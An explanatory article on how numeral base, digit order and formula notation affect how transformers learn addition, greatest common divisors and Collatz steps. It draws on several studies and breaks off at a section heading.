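# How Input Notation Affects Transformers Learning Arithmetic and Symbolic Mathematics

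## How a transformer reads and writes numbers and formulas

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and produces another, one symbol at a time. Almost all large language models are transformers, and researchers also train small ones from scratch on a single kind of mathematics, such as adding integers or integrating functions. In either case, someone has to decide how to write the mathematics. One hundred and sixty is 160 in decimal and 10100000 in binary, and its digits can also be written in reverse order. The value is the same each time, so it is not obvious why notation should matter to a transformer.

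Notation hardly affects a pocket calculator, because the calculator converts every numeral into one internal format before it computes anything. A transformer has no such step, and Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) point out in *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* that its only input is the written form of the text plus some information about position. They also found that when training examples are scarce, the written form can determine whether a model learns addition at all.

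### Numerals, bases and carries

In a positional numeral, the value of a digit depends on its place. The base is the number of digit symbols available, and each place is worth the base times the place to its right. The same number therefore looks quite different from one base to another:

| Base | Digits of 160 | How the digits add up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 128 + 32 |
| 6 | 4 2 4 | 4 × 36 + 2 × 6 + 4 |
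| 10 | 1 6 0 | 1 × 100 + 6 × 10 + 0 |
| 30 | 5 10 | 5 × 30 + 10 |

In base 30, the "10" in the last row is a single symbol, the digit for ten. Charton (2023), in *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, describes the choice of base as a trade-off. A small base gives long sequences, which are harder to learn, but it uses few symbols, which are easier to memorize.

The base also affects where carries occur. When people add two numbers by hand, they start from the units column. In each column they add the two digits and any carry from the right, write down the remainder after dividing by the base, and carry the quotient to the next column. In 52 + 148, the units make 10, so they write 0 and carry 1. The tens make 5 + 4 + 1 = 10, so they again write 0 and carry 1, and the hundreds make 2. In base 16, adding the digits 2 and 8 would produce no carry, because base 16 has a single symbol for ten.

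The digits in the tens column of this example sum to 9, so the column passes on a carry only if it receives one. If the second number were 147, the answer would be 199. Raising the 147 to 148 makes the answer 200, which changes every digit. A run of positions through which a carry travels in this way is called a carry chain, and it can make the leading digit of a sum depend on the lowest digits of the inputs.

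Ordinary numerals are written in leading-digit-first order, with the most significant digit on the left. Units-first order, also called reversed order, starts with the least significant digit, so 160 becomes 0 6 1.

### Three ways to write a formula

Formulas can also be written in different notations. The expression 2 + 3 × (5 + 2) is in infix notation, where each operator stands between the things it operates on (its operands). A reader needs the brackets and the convention that multiplication comes before addition. Without the brackets, the value drops from 23 to 19.

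Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, who trained transformers to integrate functions and solve differential equations, treat an expression as a tree. For this expression the first plus sign is at the top. One branch holds the 2 and the other holds the multiplication, which in turn has the 3 and the inner sum below it. Prefix notation writes each operator before its branches:

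+ 2 × 3 + 5 2

Postfix notation writes each operator after them:

2 3 5 2 + × +

A reader evaluates the postfix version from left to right, applying each operator to the two most recent values. The 5 and 2 become 7, then 3 and 7 become 21, and 2 and 21 become 23. Neither prefix nor postfix needs brackets, as long as each operator always takes the same number of operands. Both use seven symbols here, while infix uses nine. Lample and Charton chose prefix partly because it makes the sequences shorter.

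### From symbols to vectors

A fixed procedure called a tokenizer first cuts text into tokens, the units that the model reads and writes in one step. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) describes the steps that follow. The model has a finite vocabulary of tokens and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. Training adjusts the embeddings, which typically start out random, so at first the embedding of 7 is no closer to that of 8 than to that of a multiplication sign. The model has to learn from examples even that 8 comes after 7.

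Researchers who train small models on arithmetic usually make each digit a token, but large language models often put several digits in one token. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) explains that the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-5 splits a string of digits into groups of three from the left, and any one or two digits left over form the last group. It would split 1234567 into 123, 456 and 7, and the model would receive three tokens that don't directly show which digits they contain.

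The model also needs information about the order of the tokens. In the basic design, it adds a second list of numbers, the positional embedding, which depends only on the token's position in the sequence. Phuong and Hutter note that without it the network would treat its input as an unordered bag of tokens, in which 160 and 610 are the same. But a digit's position in the sequence doesn't determine its place value. The 8 comes first in both 832 and 8321, but it means eight hundred in 832 and eight thousand in 8321. To tell them apart, the model has to work out how many digits follow.

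### Attention and layers

Tokens exchange information through a mechanism called attention. For the position it is currently processing, the network computes a query vector q. For every position it may look at, it computes a key vector k and a value vector v. The weight it gives to position t is

weight(t) = exp(q · k(t) / √d) / Σ exp(q · k(u) / √d),

where d is the length of the query and key vectors and the sum runs over all visible positions u. The weights add up to one, and the result is the weighted average of the value vectors. Suppose a model is about to write the tens digit of a sum. A useful attention pattern would put most of the weight on the tens digits of the two inputs, wherever they happen to stand. Several such computations, known as heads, run side by side. A small network then processes each position separately, and the two stages together make up one layer.

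Experiments on notation use two kinds of transformer. The original transformer, designed for translation, is an encoder-decoder. Its encoder reads the whole input, and every input token can attend to every other. Its decoder then writes the answer, attending to the encoded input and to what it has already written. A decoder-only transformer, such as a GPT model, processes the question and answer as one sequence in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. It therefore processes the first digit of a number without access to the digits that follow, and can combine the digits only at later positions.

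A transformer has a fixed number of layers, however difficult the problem. One run through all of them, called a forward pass, produces one output token, which the model appends to the sequence before running again to produce the next. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, estimate how long a chain of dependent operations can fit into a single pass. For Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google, their upper bound is 4370 + 8 log₂T elementary steps, where T is the number of tokens. Doubling the input length adds only eight steps to the bound. Within a pass, a transformer does a lot of work in parallel, but a longer problem allows almost no additional steps that must be done in sequence.

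Writing out intermediate steps, in what is called a scratchpad or chain of thought, gets around this limit because each step goes back in as input and the next forward pass can build on it. A model that must answer at once has to do all the computation for the next token in one pass. The survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) reports a proof that with T written steps, a transformer of constant depth can reproduce any Boolean circuit of size T.

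To answer 52 + 148 leading digit first, a model must work out both carries before it can write the 2. Nogueira and colleagues contrast this with units-first order, where each new digit requires only two input digits and the carry from the previous step. Lookahead means having to work out a later part of the answer in order to write the current token. Formulas can require it too, since a model writing in prefix notation has to choose the outermost operator first.

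A transformer can in principle solve problems that require lookahead. In addition, for example, a carry enters a column exactly when the nearest column to its right that does not sum to 9 sums to 10 or more. Attention could in principle let the network find that column without stepping through the ones between. But the network has to learn this from examples, and it may need more of them than for a problem without lookahead.

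### What "sensitive to notation" can mean

Most studies of arithmetic report exact-match accuracy, the share of answers with every symbol correct. An answer with one wrong digit scores zero, just like one that is entirely wrong. This is a sensible rule for arithmetic, but it means that part of the gap between two notations can come from the length of the answer alone. Suppose a model gets each digit right 99% of the time, independently of the others. It would write 160 correctly 98% of the time in base 30, which takes two digits, but only 92% of the time in base 2, which takes eight. Real errors are not fully independent, but Bie and colleagues found something close to this pattern in large language models, where each column on the edge of a carry seemed to add its own roughly constant risk of a mistake.

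Even with a common measure, researchers who say that a transformer is sensitive to notation may be describing quite different results. One is a difference in sample efficiency, where the model needs fewer training examples in one notation than in another to reach the same accuracy. Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, trained transformers on a single step of the Collatz sequence, which halves an even number and turns an odd number n into 3n + 1. The model needed about 400 different training integers in base 6 to get 90% of unseen integers right, and about 6,000 in base 8. With enough training integers, it reached full accuracy in every base. Nogueira and colleagues found a similar pattern in the addition of numbers of up to 30 digits. Accuracy differed widely between notations after 1,000 examples, but after 10 million it was above 99.9% for nearly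 all of them.

In other experiments the gap remains after very long training. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, used a harder task that combines a variable number of Collatz steps. After about 300 million examples per base, accuracy was 99.7% in base 24 and 25% in base 3. Accuracy in these runs rose in sudden jumps with long flat stretches between them, so a base that seemed stuck when training stopped might have improved later. Still, about 300 million examples per base were not enough to close the gap.

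A notation can also affect length generalization, the ability to answer correctly on numbers longer than any in the training set. A model that makes no mistakes at familiar lengths can fail completely on longer numbers. Nogueira and colleagues trained versions of T5, an encoder-decoder language model, on numbers of up to 15 digits. The three larger versions, the biggest with 3 billion parameters, all scored zero on 20-digit numbers.

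When a model fails on longer inputs, the cause is hard to identify. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, observe that a longer input includes positions that were absent from training, so the model may fail even if it has learned the task. Performance on longer inputs also depends heavily on how the model encodes position. RoPE, the scheme most large language models use, handles them poorly, while ALiBi, which reduces attention to distant tokens, handles them better. In some tests, using no positional encoding worked best. This can work in a decoder because each token attends only to earlier ones, which lets the model infer their order. A notation that seems to prevent length generalization under one scheme might therefore do well under another.

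### People and networks

The usual explanation for why notation matters to people is that working memory holds only a few items and attention moves from one thing to the next, so a good notation keeps on paper what a person cannot keep in mind. The column method of addition fits this account well because it lines up digits with the same place value, deals with one column at a time and records each carry.

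A transformer can access all the earlier tokens at once, so it needs reminders less than a person does. But it has a fixed number of layers for each new token, must produce its answer in the order the notation requires, and cannot go back and change a digit. Limits like these might make some notations harder to learn or use than others with the same content, though not necessarily the same notations that people find hard.

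Bie and colleagues asked several models, including GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, to add numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Many of the errors were ones that schoolchildren make, such as missing a carry or misaligning the two numbers. But the models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on shorter ones, and the researchers describe the overall pattern as "neither strictly human-like nor purely compositional".

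Better results with one notation than another are not enough to show whether networks need different help from notation than people do. The notation may make the task easier for any learner, or the training examples may happen to favour it. A language model may also do better with a notation because it is common in the model's training text.

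## Number base and divisibility in learning the greatest common divisor

The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two integers is the largest integer that divides both. The GCD of 160 and 120 is 40, whatever base they are written in. But when Charton trained transformers to compute GCDs, the base determined whether a network was right 97% of the time or learned almost nothing. A few simple rules account for nearly every answer the networks gave, including the wrong ones, so we can work out how the base affected them.

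### The experiment

Charton used encoder-decoder transformers with four layers, eight attention heads and vectors of 512 numbers. Each problem was a pair of integers drawn uniformly from 1 to one million. Charton wrote each integer in base B as a plus sign followed by its digits, with one token per digit, so in base 10 the pair 8 and 12 became + 8 + 1 2 and the correct output was + 4. The networks trained on newly generated pairs, and Charton tested them after every 300,000 examples, which he called an epoch. With a trillion possible pairs, almost no test pair would have appeared in training.

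Charton tested the networks on two sets of 100,000 pairs each. The natural test set was drawn in the same way as the training pairs. Small GCDs dominate such a set, because two random integers have GCD k with probability of about 6/(π²k²), which is 61% for a GCD of 1, 15% for 2 and 0.06% for 31. The stratified test set contained about 1,000 pairs for each GCD from 1 to 100, and Charton used it to count how many of these 100 values a network got right.

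| Base | Primes dividing the base | Accuracy on natural set | GCDs correct, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 81.6% | 7 |
| 10 | 2, 5 | 84.7% | 13 |
| 11 | 11 | 61.8% | 2 |
| 30 | 2, 3, 5 | 94.7% | 27 |
| 31 | 31 | 61.3% | 2 |
| 420 | 2, 3, 5, 7 | 96.8% | 38 |

A program that always answered 1 would score 6/π², or about 61%, on the natural set. The base 31 network barely beat that, and the only GCDs it got right were 1 and 31. The base 30 network scored 33 percentage points higher. The trade-off between sequence length and vocabulary size can't explain this gap, because numerals in the two bases are almost equally long and use almost the same number of symbols.

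### Three rules for every answer

Charton found that three rules describe the networks' answers:

1. A network gives the same answer to almost all pairs (99.9%) that have the same GCD, even when that answer is wrong.
2. The GCDs it gets right are products of primes that divide the base. In base 10 they are the products of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 with 1, 5 or 25.
3. For any other GCD, it gives the largest of these correct values that divides the true one. In base 10 it answers 5 when the GCD is 15, and 1 when the GCD is 7.

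The reason lies in the last digits of a numeral. Any integer a can be split as

a = q × Bⁿ + r,

where r is the number formed by its last n digits in base B. If f divides Bⁿ, then f divides a exactly when it divides r, and the other digits make no difference. In base 10, 4 divides 100, so the last two digits settle whether a number is a multiple of 4. By contrast, 3 shares no factor with 10. Whatever the last few digits are, about a third of the numbers that end in them are multiples of 3, so the ending gives no clue. In a prime base such as 31, the only divisors that the ending reveals are powers of 31 itself, which show up as zeros at the end.

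The pair 160 and 120 shows how much this matters:

- In base 2 the numbers are 10100000 and 1111000. They end in five zeros and three zeros, so the largest power of 2 that divides both is 2³, and the rules give 8.
- In base 10, 40 divides 1000, so the last three digits are enough to test for it. The rules give 40, the correct answer.
- In base 31 the digits are 5 5 and 3 27. Neither number ends in zero, and the rules give 1.

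For pairs with a GCD of 40, Charton's base 2 network output 8 and the base 10 network output 40, each in 99.9% of cases, while the base 31 network always output 1.

The rules also account for the accuracy figures. If a network gets every product of the base's primes right and nothing else, adding up the probabilities of those GCDs gives

accuracy = 6/π² × ∏ p²/(p² − 1),

where the product runs over the primes p that divide B. This comes to 84.4% for base 10, 95.0% for base 30, 60.9% for base 31 and 97.0% for base 420, all within half a point of what Charton measured. (Charton's appendix uses a different formula for bases with several primes. It gives 88.6% for base 10 and fits less well.)

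The results are easy to reproduce. *Int2Int* (Charton, 2025), the manual for a public version of the code, describes a run in base 1000 that reached 83% accuracy after one epoch. The log lists eight GCDs that the network almost always got right: 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 20 and 40. All are products of 2 and 5, the primes that divide 1000.

In effect, the network sorts pairs into classes by the divisors it can detect. If it can't distinguish a GCD of 7 from a GCD of 1, it outputs 1 for both because 1 is the most common GCD in that class. Charton tested this by making all GCDs from 1 to 100 equally common in training. The base 10 network still formed the same kind of classes, but its prediction for each class now changed from one epoch to the next. At epoch 266 it predicted 1 for the class that contains 1, 3, 7 and 9, and its accuracy on the natural set was 81%. One epoch later it predicted 11 or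 19 for the same class, and accuracy fell to 6%, although it could distinguish as many classes as before.

### What a base makes easy to detect

Whether a base 31 number is even depends on all of its digits. Since 31 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2, 3 or 5, a base 31 number is a multiple of one of these primes exactly when the sum of its digits is. In base 31, 160 has the digits 5 and 5, which add up to 10, and 120 has the digits 3 and 27, which add up to 30, so both numbers are multiples of 2 and of 5. Decimal has the same test for 3 and 9. The base therefore determines which divisors a network can detect from the last digit or two and which require it to combine all the digits.

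Transformers are known to have trouble with the second kind of test. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, discuss the standard example, deciding whether a string of bits contains an even number of ones. Parameters that solve this task exist, but training fails to find them. Their own proof is less informative about the GCD networks, because it concerns very long inputs and rules out some functions that depend on a single symbol.

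If the base matters because of how numerals end, it should stop mattering once the notation shows divisibility in another way. In *Studying number theory with deep learning*, Lowry-Duda (2025) wrote each integer as a list of its remainders after division by the first 100 primes, so a multiple of 3 has a 0 in the place for 3. The transformers had to predict whether a number was squarefree, meaning no square larger than 1 divides it. They were right 70.6% of the time, compared with 60.8% (6/π² again) for always guessing yes. The base used for writing the remainders had no strong effect.

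Given only a number's list of remainders, however, Lowry-Duda's networks did no better than chance at telling whether it was in the lower or upper half of the range, which is easy to see from the leading digits of an ordinary numeral. Charton also trained networks to compare two fractions, a task that depends on their size, and these networks scored at least 99.9% in bases 10, 30, 31 and 1000.

Some properties are probably hard to learn in any of these notations. The Möbius function of a squarefree number is 1 if the number has an even count of prime factors and −1 if the count is odd. Pozdnyakov (2026) proved in *On (not) learning the Möbius function* that a standard training method fails to learn this function for large inputs, whether the network receives digits in a prime base or remainders. The proof covers fully connected networks, which are simpler than transformers. By contrast, counting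 only the factors of 2 is easy in binary, because the count equals the number of zeros at the end.

### Larger networks and longer training

Making the network bigger hardly helped. In base 30, a one-layer transformer with fewer than 300,000 parameters reached 93.3% accuracy, and a 24-layer one with 714 million reached 93.4%. In base 31, every size reached about 61%. Charton also tried two kinds of recurrent network, which read a sequence one token at a time, without a transformer's attention mechanism. They too got 2 GCDs right in base 31, and between 34 and 38 in base 420.

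Longer training helped, but progress came in sudden steps. The base 30 network soon got 17 GCDs right. It learned 25 around epoch 50, along with 50, 75 and 100. It learned 8 around epoch 220 and 27 around epoch 660, each with some of its multiples, which brought the total to 27 correct GCDs. Testing divisibility by 8 or 27 in base 30 requires the last three digits, and large GCDs are also rare in the training data. When Charton drew 5% of the training examples so that all GCDs were equally common among them, the network learned the same GCDs by epoch 175.

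In some large bases, networks eventually learned small primes that do not divide the base. One base 1000 network got 13 GCDs right after 84 epochs, then seemed to stop learning for about 100 epochs. Its accuracy on pairs with a GCD of 3 was 0.2% at epoch 188 and 93% five epochs later, after it had seen only about 100,000 more such pairs. It then learned multiples of 3, and by epoch 220 it got 22 GCDs right. In base 2023, which is 7 × 17², learning 2, 3 and 4 raised accuracy from 63% to 91%.

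Charton compares these jumps to grokking, in which a network suddenly generalizes long after memorizing its training set. The two are only partly alike, because these networks had no fixed training set to memorize. They seem to have learned a sieve, in which each new prime splits every existing class into multiples and non-multiples of that prime. The network predicts a GCD correctly once it can detect all the prime powers that divide it. This method does not use Euclid's algorithm, the usual way to find a GCD by repeated division.

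Large bases may help because they make numerals short. In base 1000, a number below one million has at most two digits, so testing divisibility by 3 requires combining at most two digits. But short numerals are not enough, since more than 99% of these numbers also have at most two digits in base 997, where the best of three networks was still correct only when the GCD was 1 after 700 epochs.

### Training on smaller numbers

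All these results come from networks trained on uniformly drawn integers, 90% of which are larger than 100,000. Such a network almost never sees an example like the GCD of 6 and 9. Charton therefore trained a new set of networks on log-uniform operands, which means drawing the logarithm of each number uniformly, so that one-digit decimal numbers are as common as six-digit ones. Both numbers were below 10 in 3% of the examples and below 100 in 11%. The test sets stayed the same, still full of large numbers. These were the results after 1,000 epochs, or 300 million examples:

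| Base | Accuracy on natural set | GCDs correct, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.4% | 25 |
| 10 | 97.6% | 48 |
| 11 | 97.4% | 43 |
| 30 | 98.2% | 56 |
| 31 | 97.2% | 44 |
| 420 | 98.1% | 59 |
| 2401 | 99.1% | 73 |

Accuracy was now between 94% and 99% in every base Charton tried. In base 31 it rose from 61.3% to 97.2%, and the gap to base 30 shrank from 33 percentage points to one.

In base 31, a network thousands of times larger than the smallest one made no progress, but a four-layer network with different training examples learned the task well. This is strong evidence that a prime base does not impose a fixed limit on what a transformer can learn about divisibility. The architecture could represent the necessary tests, but networks trained on uniform operands did not learn them.

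The base still matters, but accuracy on the natural set understates its effect, because a network that handles only the products of 2, 3 and 5 already scores 95% on that set. On the stratified set, networks using base 30 get 12 more GCDs right than those using base 31 (down from 25), and the number correct ranges from 25 to 73 across all bases. The networks still learn the divisors of the base first, then other small primes roughly in order. After 1,000 epochs, they had learned all the primes up to 5 in base 2, up to 11 in base 10 and up to 23 in base 1024. The best results now come from large bases, including 2401, a power of 7, so having many small prime factors is no longer the main advantage.

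Making large GCDs more common as well brought the number of correct GCDs to between 87 and 91 in every base above 1000. Reusing training examples can also change the result. Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, kept base 1000 and uniform operands and trained networks on about a billion examples. The networks got 27 GCDs right on average when almost every example was new, and 62 when the training data consisted of 25 million pairs repeated about 42 times each.

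Charton suggests that small numbers help so much with large ones because networks can memorize the easy cases and build on them, much as children learn multiplication tables. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) offers a partial theoretical parallel. It studies networks that must find which few bits of a long input determine the answer, where the answer depends on whether an even or odd number of those bits are on. It proves that a network can learn this in fewer steps if it first sees inputs with few bits on. If such inputs are very rare and mixed in with the rest, they have little effect. Charton's networks saw small and large numbers mixed throughout training, but small ones were common.

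Something similar happens in modular addition, where a network adds many numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number. *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization* (2024) proposes adding training examples in which more of the numbers are zero. According to *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (2026), without some bias towards easier examples, a network can't fit its training data with a practical amount of computing.

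Better training data does not always close the gap between bases. *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers* (Africa, Kapoor and Sorg, 2025) used a setup like Charton's for a harder problem, finding the remainder when aᵇ is divided by c. Drawing a and b log-uniformly raised accuracy in base 1000 from 13% to 80%. But with log-uniform operands, results were still clearly worse in the prime bases 1013 and 1279 than in bases 999 and 1000. That comparison stopped after 1,000 epochs, and the best network in the study took about 3,000 to pass 80%, so the networks using prime bases may only have been learning more slowly. In Charton and Narayanan's Collatz experiments, rebalancing the training examples did not really improve results in any base and sometimes made them much worse.

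## Number base and carries in learning Collatz steps

The Collatz map halves an even number n and turns an odd one into 3n + 1. In 1937 Lothar Collatz conjectured that repeating the map leads every starting number to 1. The map is a useful test for transformers because it combines a decision (whether the number is even) with arithmetic that passes carries between digits. A network can find many GCDs by checking the last digits of the numbers, but to compute a Collatz step it has to write out a whole new number, so it must also handle carries.

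### A step with two loops

When n is odd, 3n + 1 is always even, so the next move is always a halving. Charton and Narayanan merge the two moves into one, (3n + 1)/2. Starting from 7, this gives

7 → 11 → 17 → 26 → 13.

They trained transformers to make several of these moves at once. Their long Collatz step starts from an odd number, applies (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even, and then halves until the result is odd. It takes 7 to 13, with three runs of the first loop and one run of the second. If the first loop runs k times and the second m times, the answer is

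κ(n) = ((3/2)ᵏ × (n + 1) − 1) / 2ᵐ.

For n = 7, the top of the fraction is 27/8 × 8 − 1 = 26, and halving it once gives 13.

The hard part is that k and m vary with n. k is the number of 1s at the end of n in binary, so for 7, which is 111 in binary, k is 3. How m depends on the binary ending is less obvious, but Charton and Narayanan proved that the last k + m + 1 bits of n determine both values. For 7, these bits are 00111.

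They trained one encoder-decoder transformer for each base from 2 to 57, using about 300 million random odd numbers up to a trillion, and tested each on 100,000 more.

| Accuracy | Bases |
|---|---|
| 99.5% or more | 8, 12, 16, 24, 32, 36, 48 |
| 99–99.5% | 4, 18, 40, 56 |
| 95–99% | 2, 6, 10, 20, 28, 44, 52, 54 |
| 88–95% | 14, 22, 26, 30, 33, 34, 42, 46, 50 |
| 81–82% | 9, 15, 17, 38, 45 |
| 70–71% | 7, 21, 23, 25, 27, 31, 39, 41, 47, 49, 51 |
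| 55–66% | 5, 13, 19, 29, 35, 37, 43, 53, 55, 57 |
| 37% | 11 |
| 25% | 3 |

The networks for bases 16, 24 and 32 all reached 99.7%. Numerals in base 31 are almost the same length as in base 32, yet the base 31 network reached only 71%.

### The same endings in the same order

The accuracies in the lower half of the table cluster around a few values. To find out why, Charton and Narayanan sorted the test numbers by their binary endings, whatever base the network used. Each network was right on nearly all the numbers with a given ending (over 95%) or on almost none of them (under 1%). During training, networks in every base learned the endings in the same order:

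| Accuracy after learning them | New binary endings | Loop lengths (k, m) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 001 | (1, 1) |
| 37.5% | 1011 | (2, 1) |
| 56% | 1101 and 00111 | (1, 2) and (3, 1) |
| 72% | 00101, 10011 and 101111 | (1, 3), (2, 2) and (4, 1) |

When training stopped, the base 3 network had learned the first row, the base 11 network had learned the first two, the base 5 network had learned the first three, and the base 31 network had learned all four. Networks with similar accuracy also succeeded on mostly the same numbers. The base 15 and base 17 networks, both about 81% accurate, were either both right or both wrong on 98% of the test set.

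The base therefore changes how far a network gets, but not the order in which it learns. Charton calls the shared accuracy levels "a property of the problem, not of the representation" in *Mathematical Discovery*, his slides on the study. In the GCD experiments, by contrast, the base also determined which answers a network learned first.

Models get further in even bases because the last digit determines one or more of the number's last bits. If the base is divisible by 2ᵈ, the last digit gives the last d bits, which means five bits in base 32, three in base 24 and one in base 10. In an odd base, the last bit depends on all the digits.

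The ranking of individual odd bases is less reliable. In a second set of baseline results from the same study, accuracy is 37% for base 7 and 72% for base 45, compared with 70% and 83% in the main results. Because accuracy rises in jumps, the result for a base can differ by a whole level depending on when a jump happens. Bases 3 and 11 are last or nearly last in both sets.

It isn't clear how the networks for odd bases detect binary endings. Charton and Narayanan suspected that the networks first convert the number to binary, so they trained separate networks to convert numbers between bases. After 700 million examples, only 8 of 108 networks reached 98% accuracy, and almost all the rest scored below 0.2%. The successful networks converted from base 4 to bases 2, 8 and 32, and from base 12 to base 24. The odd-base networks therefore seem unlikely to convert the whole number, although finding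 only the last few bits would be a much smaller task.

The order of learning might reflect how common each ending is. Loop lengths k and m occur for 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵐ of odd numbers, so short loops dominate the training data. But when Charton and Narayanan made large values of k more common, no odd base exceeded 1.3% accuracy. These networks seem to have needed the easy cases to learn anything.

### Correct arithmetic with the wrong loop length

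Most wrong answers came from running a loop too few times. The base 27 network, for example, learned the cases with k = 1 only up to m = 3. For larger m, it halved only three times. The number 53 has k = 1 and m = 4, because it goes to 80 and is then halved four times, to 40, 20, 10 and 5. By this pattern the network would answer 10.

In odd bases, about 70% of the wrong answers were exactly the right answer multiplied by a power of two. As a result, a quarter of the base 27 network's answers were even, although every answer in its training data was odd. In even bases, the last digit shows whether a number is odd, and the networks nearly always wrote an odd number. Their wrong answers were usually close to the right answer multiplied by a power of two, but off by a small odd amount.

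Even the base-24 network, one of the most accurate, was never right when the first loop had to run 11 times or more. Such numbers are rare, so they hardly affect its score.

These errors suggest that the networks could multiply and halve but had trouble finding the loop lengths. But predicting only the loop lengths was no easier to learn. Networks using bases 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 got them all right, while every odd-base network got stuck at 25% accuracy by always answering k = 1 and m = 1. Networks in most even bases also did worse than on the full step. Charton and Narayanan suggest that the constant answer is hard to improve on gradually, since at least one of its two numbers is right 75% of the time. If so, the training process caused the failure, because networks in many of the same bases detected longer loops when computing the full step.

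### How far a carry travels in a single step

The long step combines two difficulties, finding the loop lengths and doing the arithmetic. Gomezjurado Gonzalez removed the loops by training transformers on a single application of the original map, in six even bases, and measured N90 for each base. N90 is the number of different training integers at which accuracy on unseen integers first reaches 90%. Training set sizes doubled from 250 upwards, and N90 values between two sizes are interpolated. Before training the networks, Gomezjurado Gonzalez recorded which bases should need fewer integers.

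Halving is easy in any even base B because each digit of n/2 depends on only two neighbouring digits of n. It is half the corresponding digit of n, rounded down, plus B/2 if the digit to the left of that one is odd.

Computing 3n + 1 starts at the units column. In each column, the digit d is tripled and added to the incoming carry c, which is 0, 1 or 2. The "+ 1" acts as a carry into the units column. As in addition, each column produces an output digit and a carry into the next column. In some bases the outgoing carry depends on the incoming one, so carry chains can form. The carry measure describes how much the outgoing carry still depends on the rest of the number once d is fixed, and is zero when d alone determines the carry.

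When the base B is a multiple of 3, each digit determines its outgoing carry regardless of the incoming carry. A digit d gives a column total between 3d and 3d + 2, and the outgoing carry increases only when the total reaches a multiple of B. If 3 divides B, the next multiple of B after 3d is at least 3d + 3, which is too large for the total to reach. In base 6, the digits 0 and 1 always produce a carry of 0, the digits 2 and 3 produce 1, and the digits 4 and 5 produce 2. In every base that is not a multiple of 3, the outgoing carry depends on the incoming carry for exactly two digits. In base 8, these are 2 and 5. The digit 2 gives a total of 6, 7 or 8, so it produces a carry of 1 if the incoming carry is 2 and a carry of 0 otherwise. In base 2, both digits depend on the incoming carry.

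The numbers 173 and 170 show what this means for a whole numeral. Since 170 is even, the Collatz map would halve it, but the pair illustrates the multiplication:

| | Base 8 | Base 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 173 | 255 | 445 |
| 170 | 252 | 442 |
| 3 × 173 + 1 = 520 | 1010 | 2224 |
| 3 × 170 + 1 = 511 | 777 | 2211 |

In both bases, the two inputs differ only in the last digit. In base 8, this changes every digit of the result and also its length, because the digits 2 and 5 pass the change in the carry on to the next column each time. In base 6, it changes only the last two digits. Mathematicians knew about this property before anyone tested it on transformers. Wolfram Science notes that multiplying by 3 in base 6, or by 2 or 5 in base 10, follows a purely local rule on digits.

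The networks' results agreed with the prediction. In two runs each, N90 was 417 and 402 in base 6, or about 410, and 5,934 and 6,523 in base 8, or about 6,200. This 15-fold gap is far larger than the differences between runs. Output length can't explain it either. The study used integers up to 200,000, which have up to seven digits in base 6 and six in base 8, so exact-match scoring put base 6 at a slight disadvantage.

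A further experiment in base 8 tested whether networks can learn long carries from short ones. Gomezjurado Gonzalez removed from the training data odd numbers whose carries travel more than two places. Accuracy on even numbers remained at 99.9%, but accuracy on odd numbers never rose above about 38%. Adding extra examples with long carries did not improve accuracy on odd numbers and lowered accuracy on even numbers to 27%.

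### Changing the multiplier, the task and the network

If carries cause the difference between bases, a different multiplier should favour different bases. Gomezjurado Gonzalez replaced 3n + 1 with 5n + 1, and the advantage moved from bases divisible by 3 to bases divisible by 5. With this multiplier, the digit alone determines the outgoing carry when 5 divides the base. In base 6, the outgoing carry also depends on the incoming carry for four of the six digits. The shift in advantage makes it unlikely that base 6 is simply a good base for transformers.

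Another experiment used division by 3, rounded down. Long division starts from the leading digit and passes a remainder to the right. In base B, a column with digit d that receives remainder r passes on the remainder of r × B + d when divided by 3. If 3 divides B, then r × B is a multiple of 3, so the new remainder depends only on d.

The remainder travels in the direction in which the network writes its answer, so Gomezjurado Gonzalez expected little difference between bases. But the networks again needed far fewer integers in bases divisible by 3:

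| Base | N90, first run | N90, second run |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 434 | 425 |
| 12 | 534 | 472 |
| 8 | 3,156 | 2,408 |
| 10 | 3,244 | 3,306 |
| 16 | 3,390 | 3,381 |
| 20 | 3,541 | 3,711 |

A rule that depends on neighbouring digits takes fewer examples to learn even when information passes between digits in the order the network writes them. The effect of the base therefore doesn't arise only because writing the leading digit first forces a network to work out carries in advance.

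Network size made little difference to the pattern. A network with 2.8 million parameters needed about 750 integers in base 6 and 6,500 in base 8, while one with 44 million needed about 370 and 4,000. A decoder-only transformer showed the same grouping of bases. After training on 1,000 integers, its accuracy was 93–95% in base 6 and 53–61% in base 12, but only 14–16% in base 8 and 11–13% in base 16. With 64,000 integers, it reached 100% in all four.

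The carry measure separates easy bases from hard ones but does not rank the bases within each group. It is zero in bases 6, 12 and 24, yet networks learned the Collatz step from fewer integers in base 6 than in the other two. One possible reason is that a larger base has more digit symbols to learn, and its shorter numerals give less practice with each. But networks needed almost the same number of integers to learn division in bases 6 and 12, so the number of digit symbols can't be the whole reason. Among the bases where the measure is positive, it falls as the base grows, while the thresholds for division rise slightly.

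### Why the best bases differ between the two tasks

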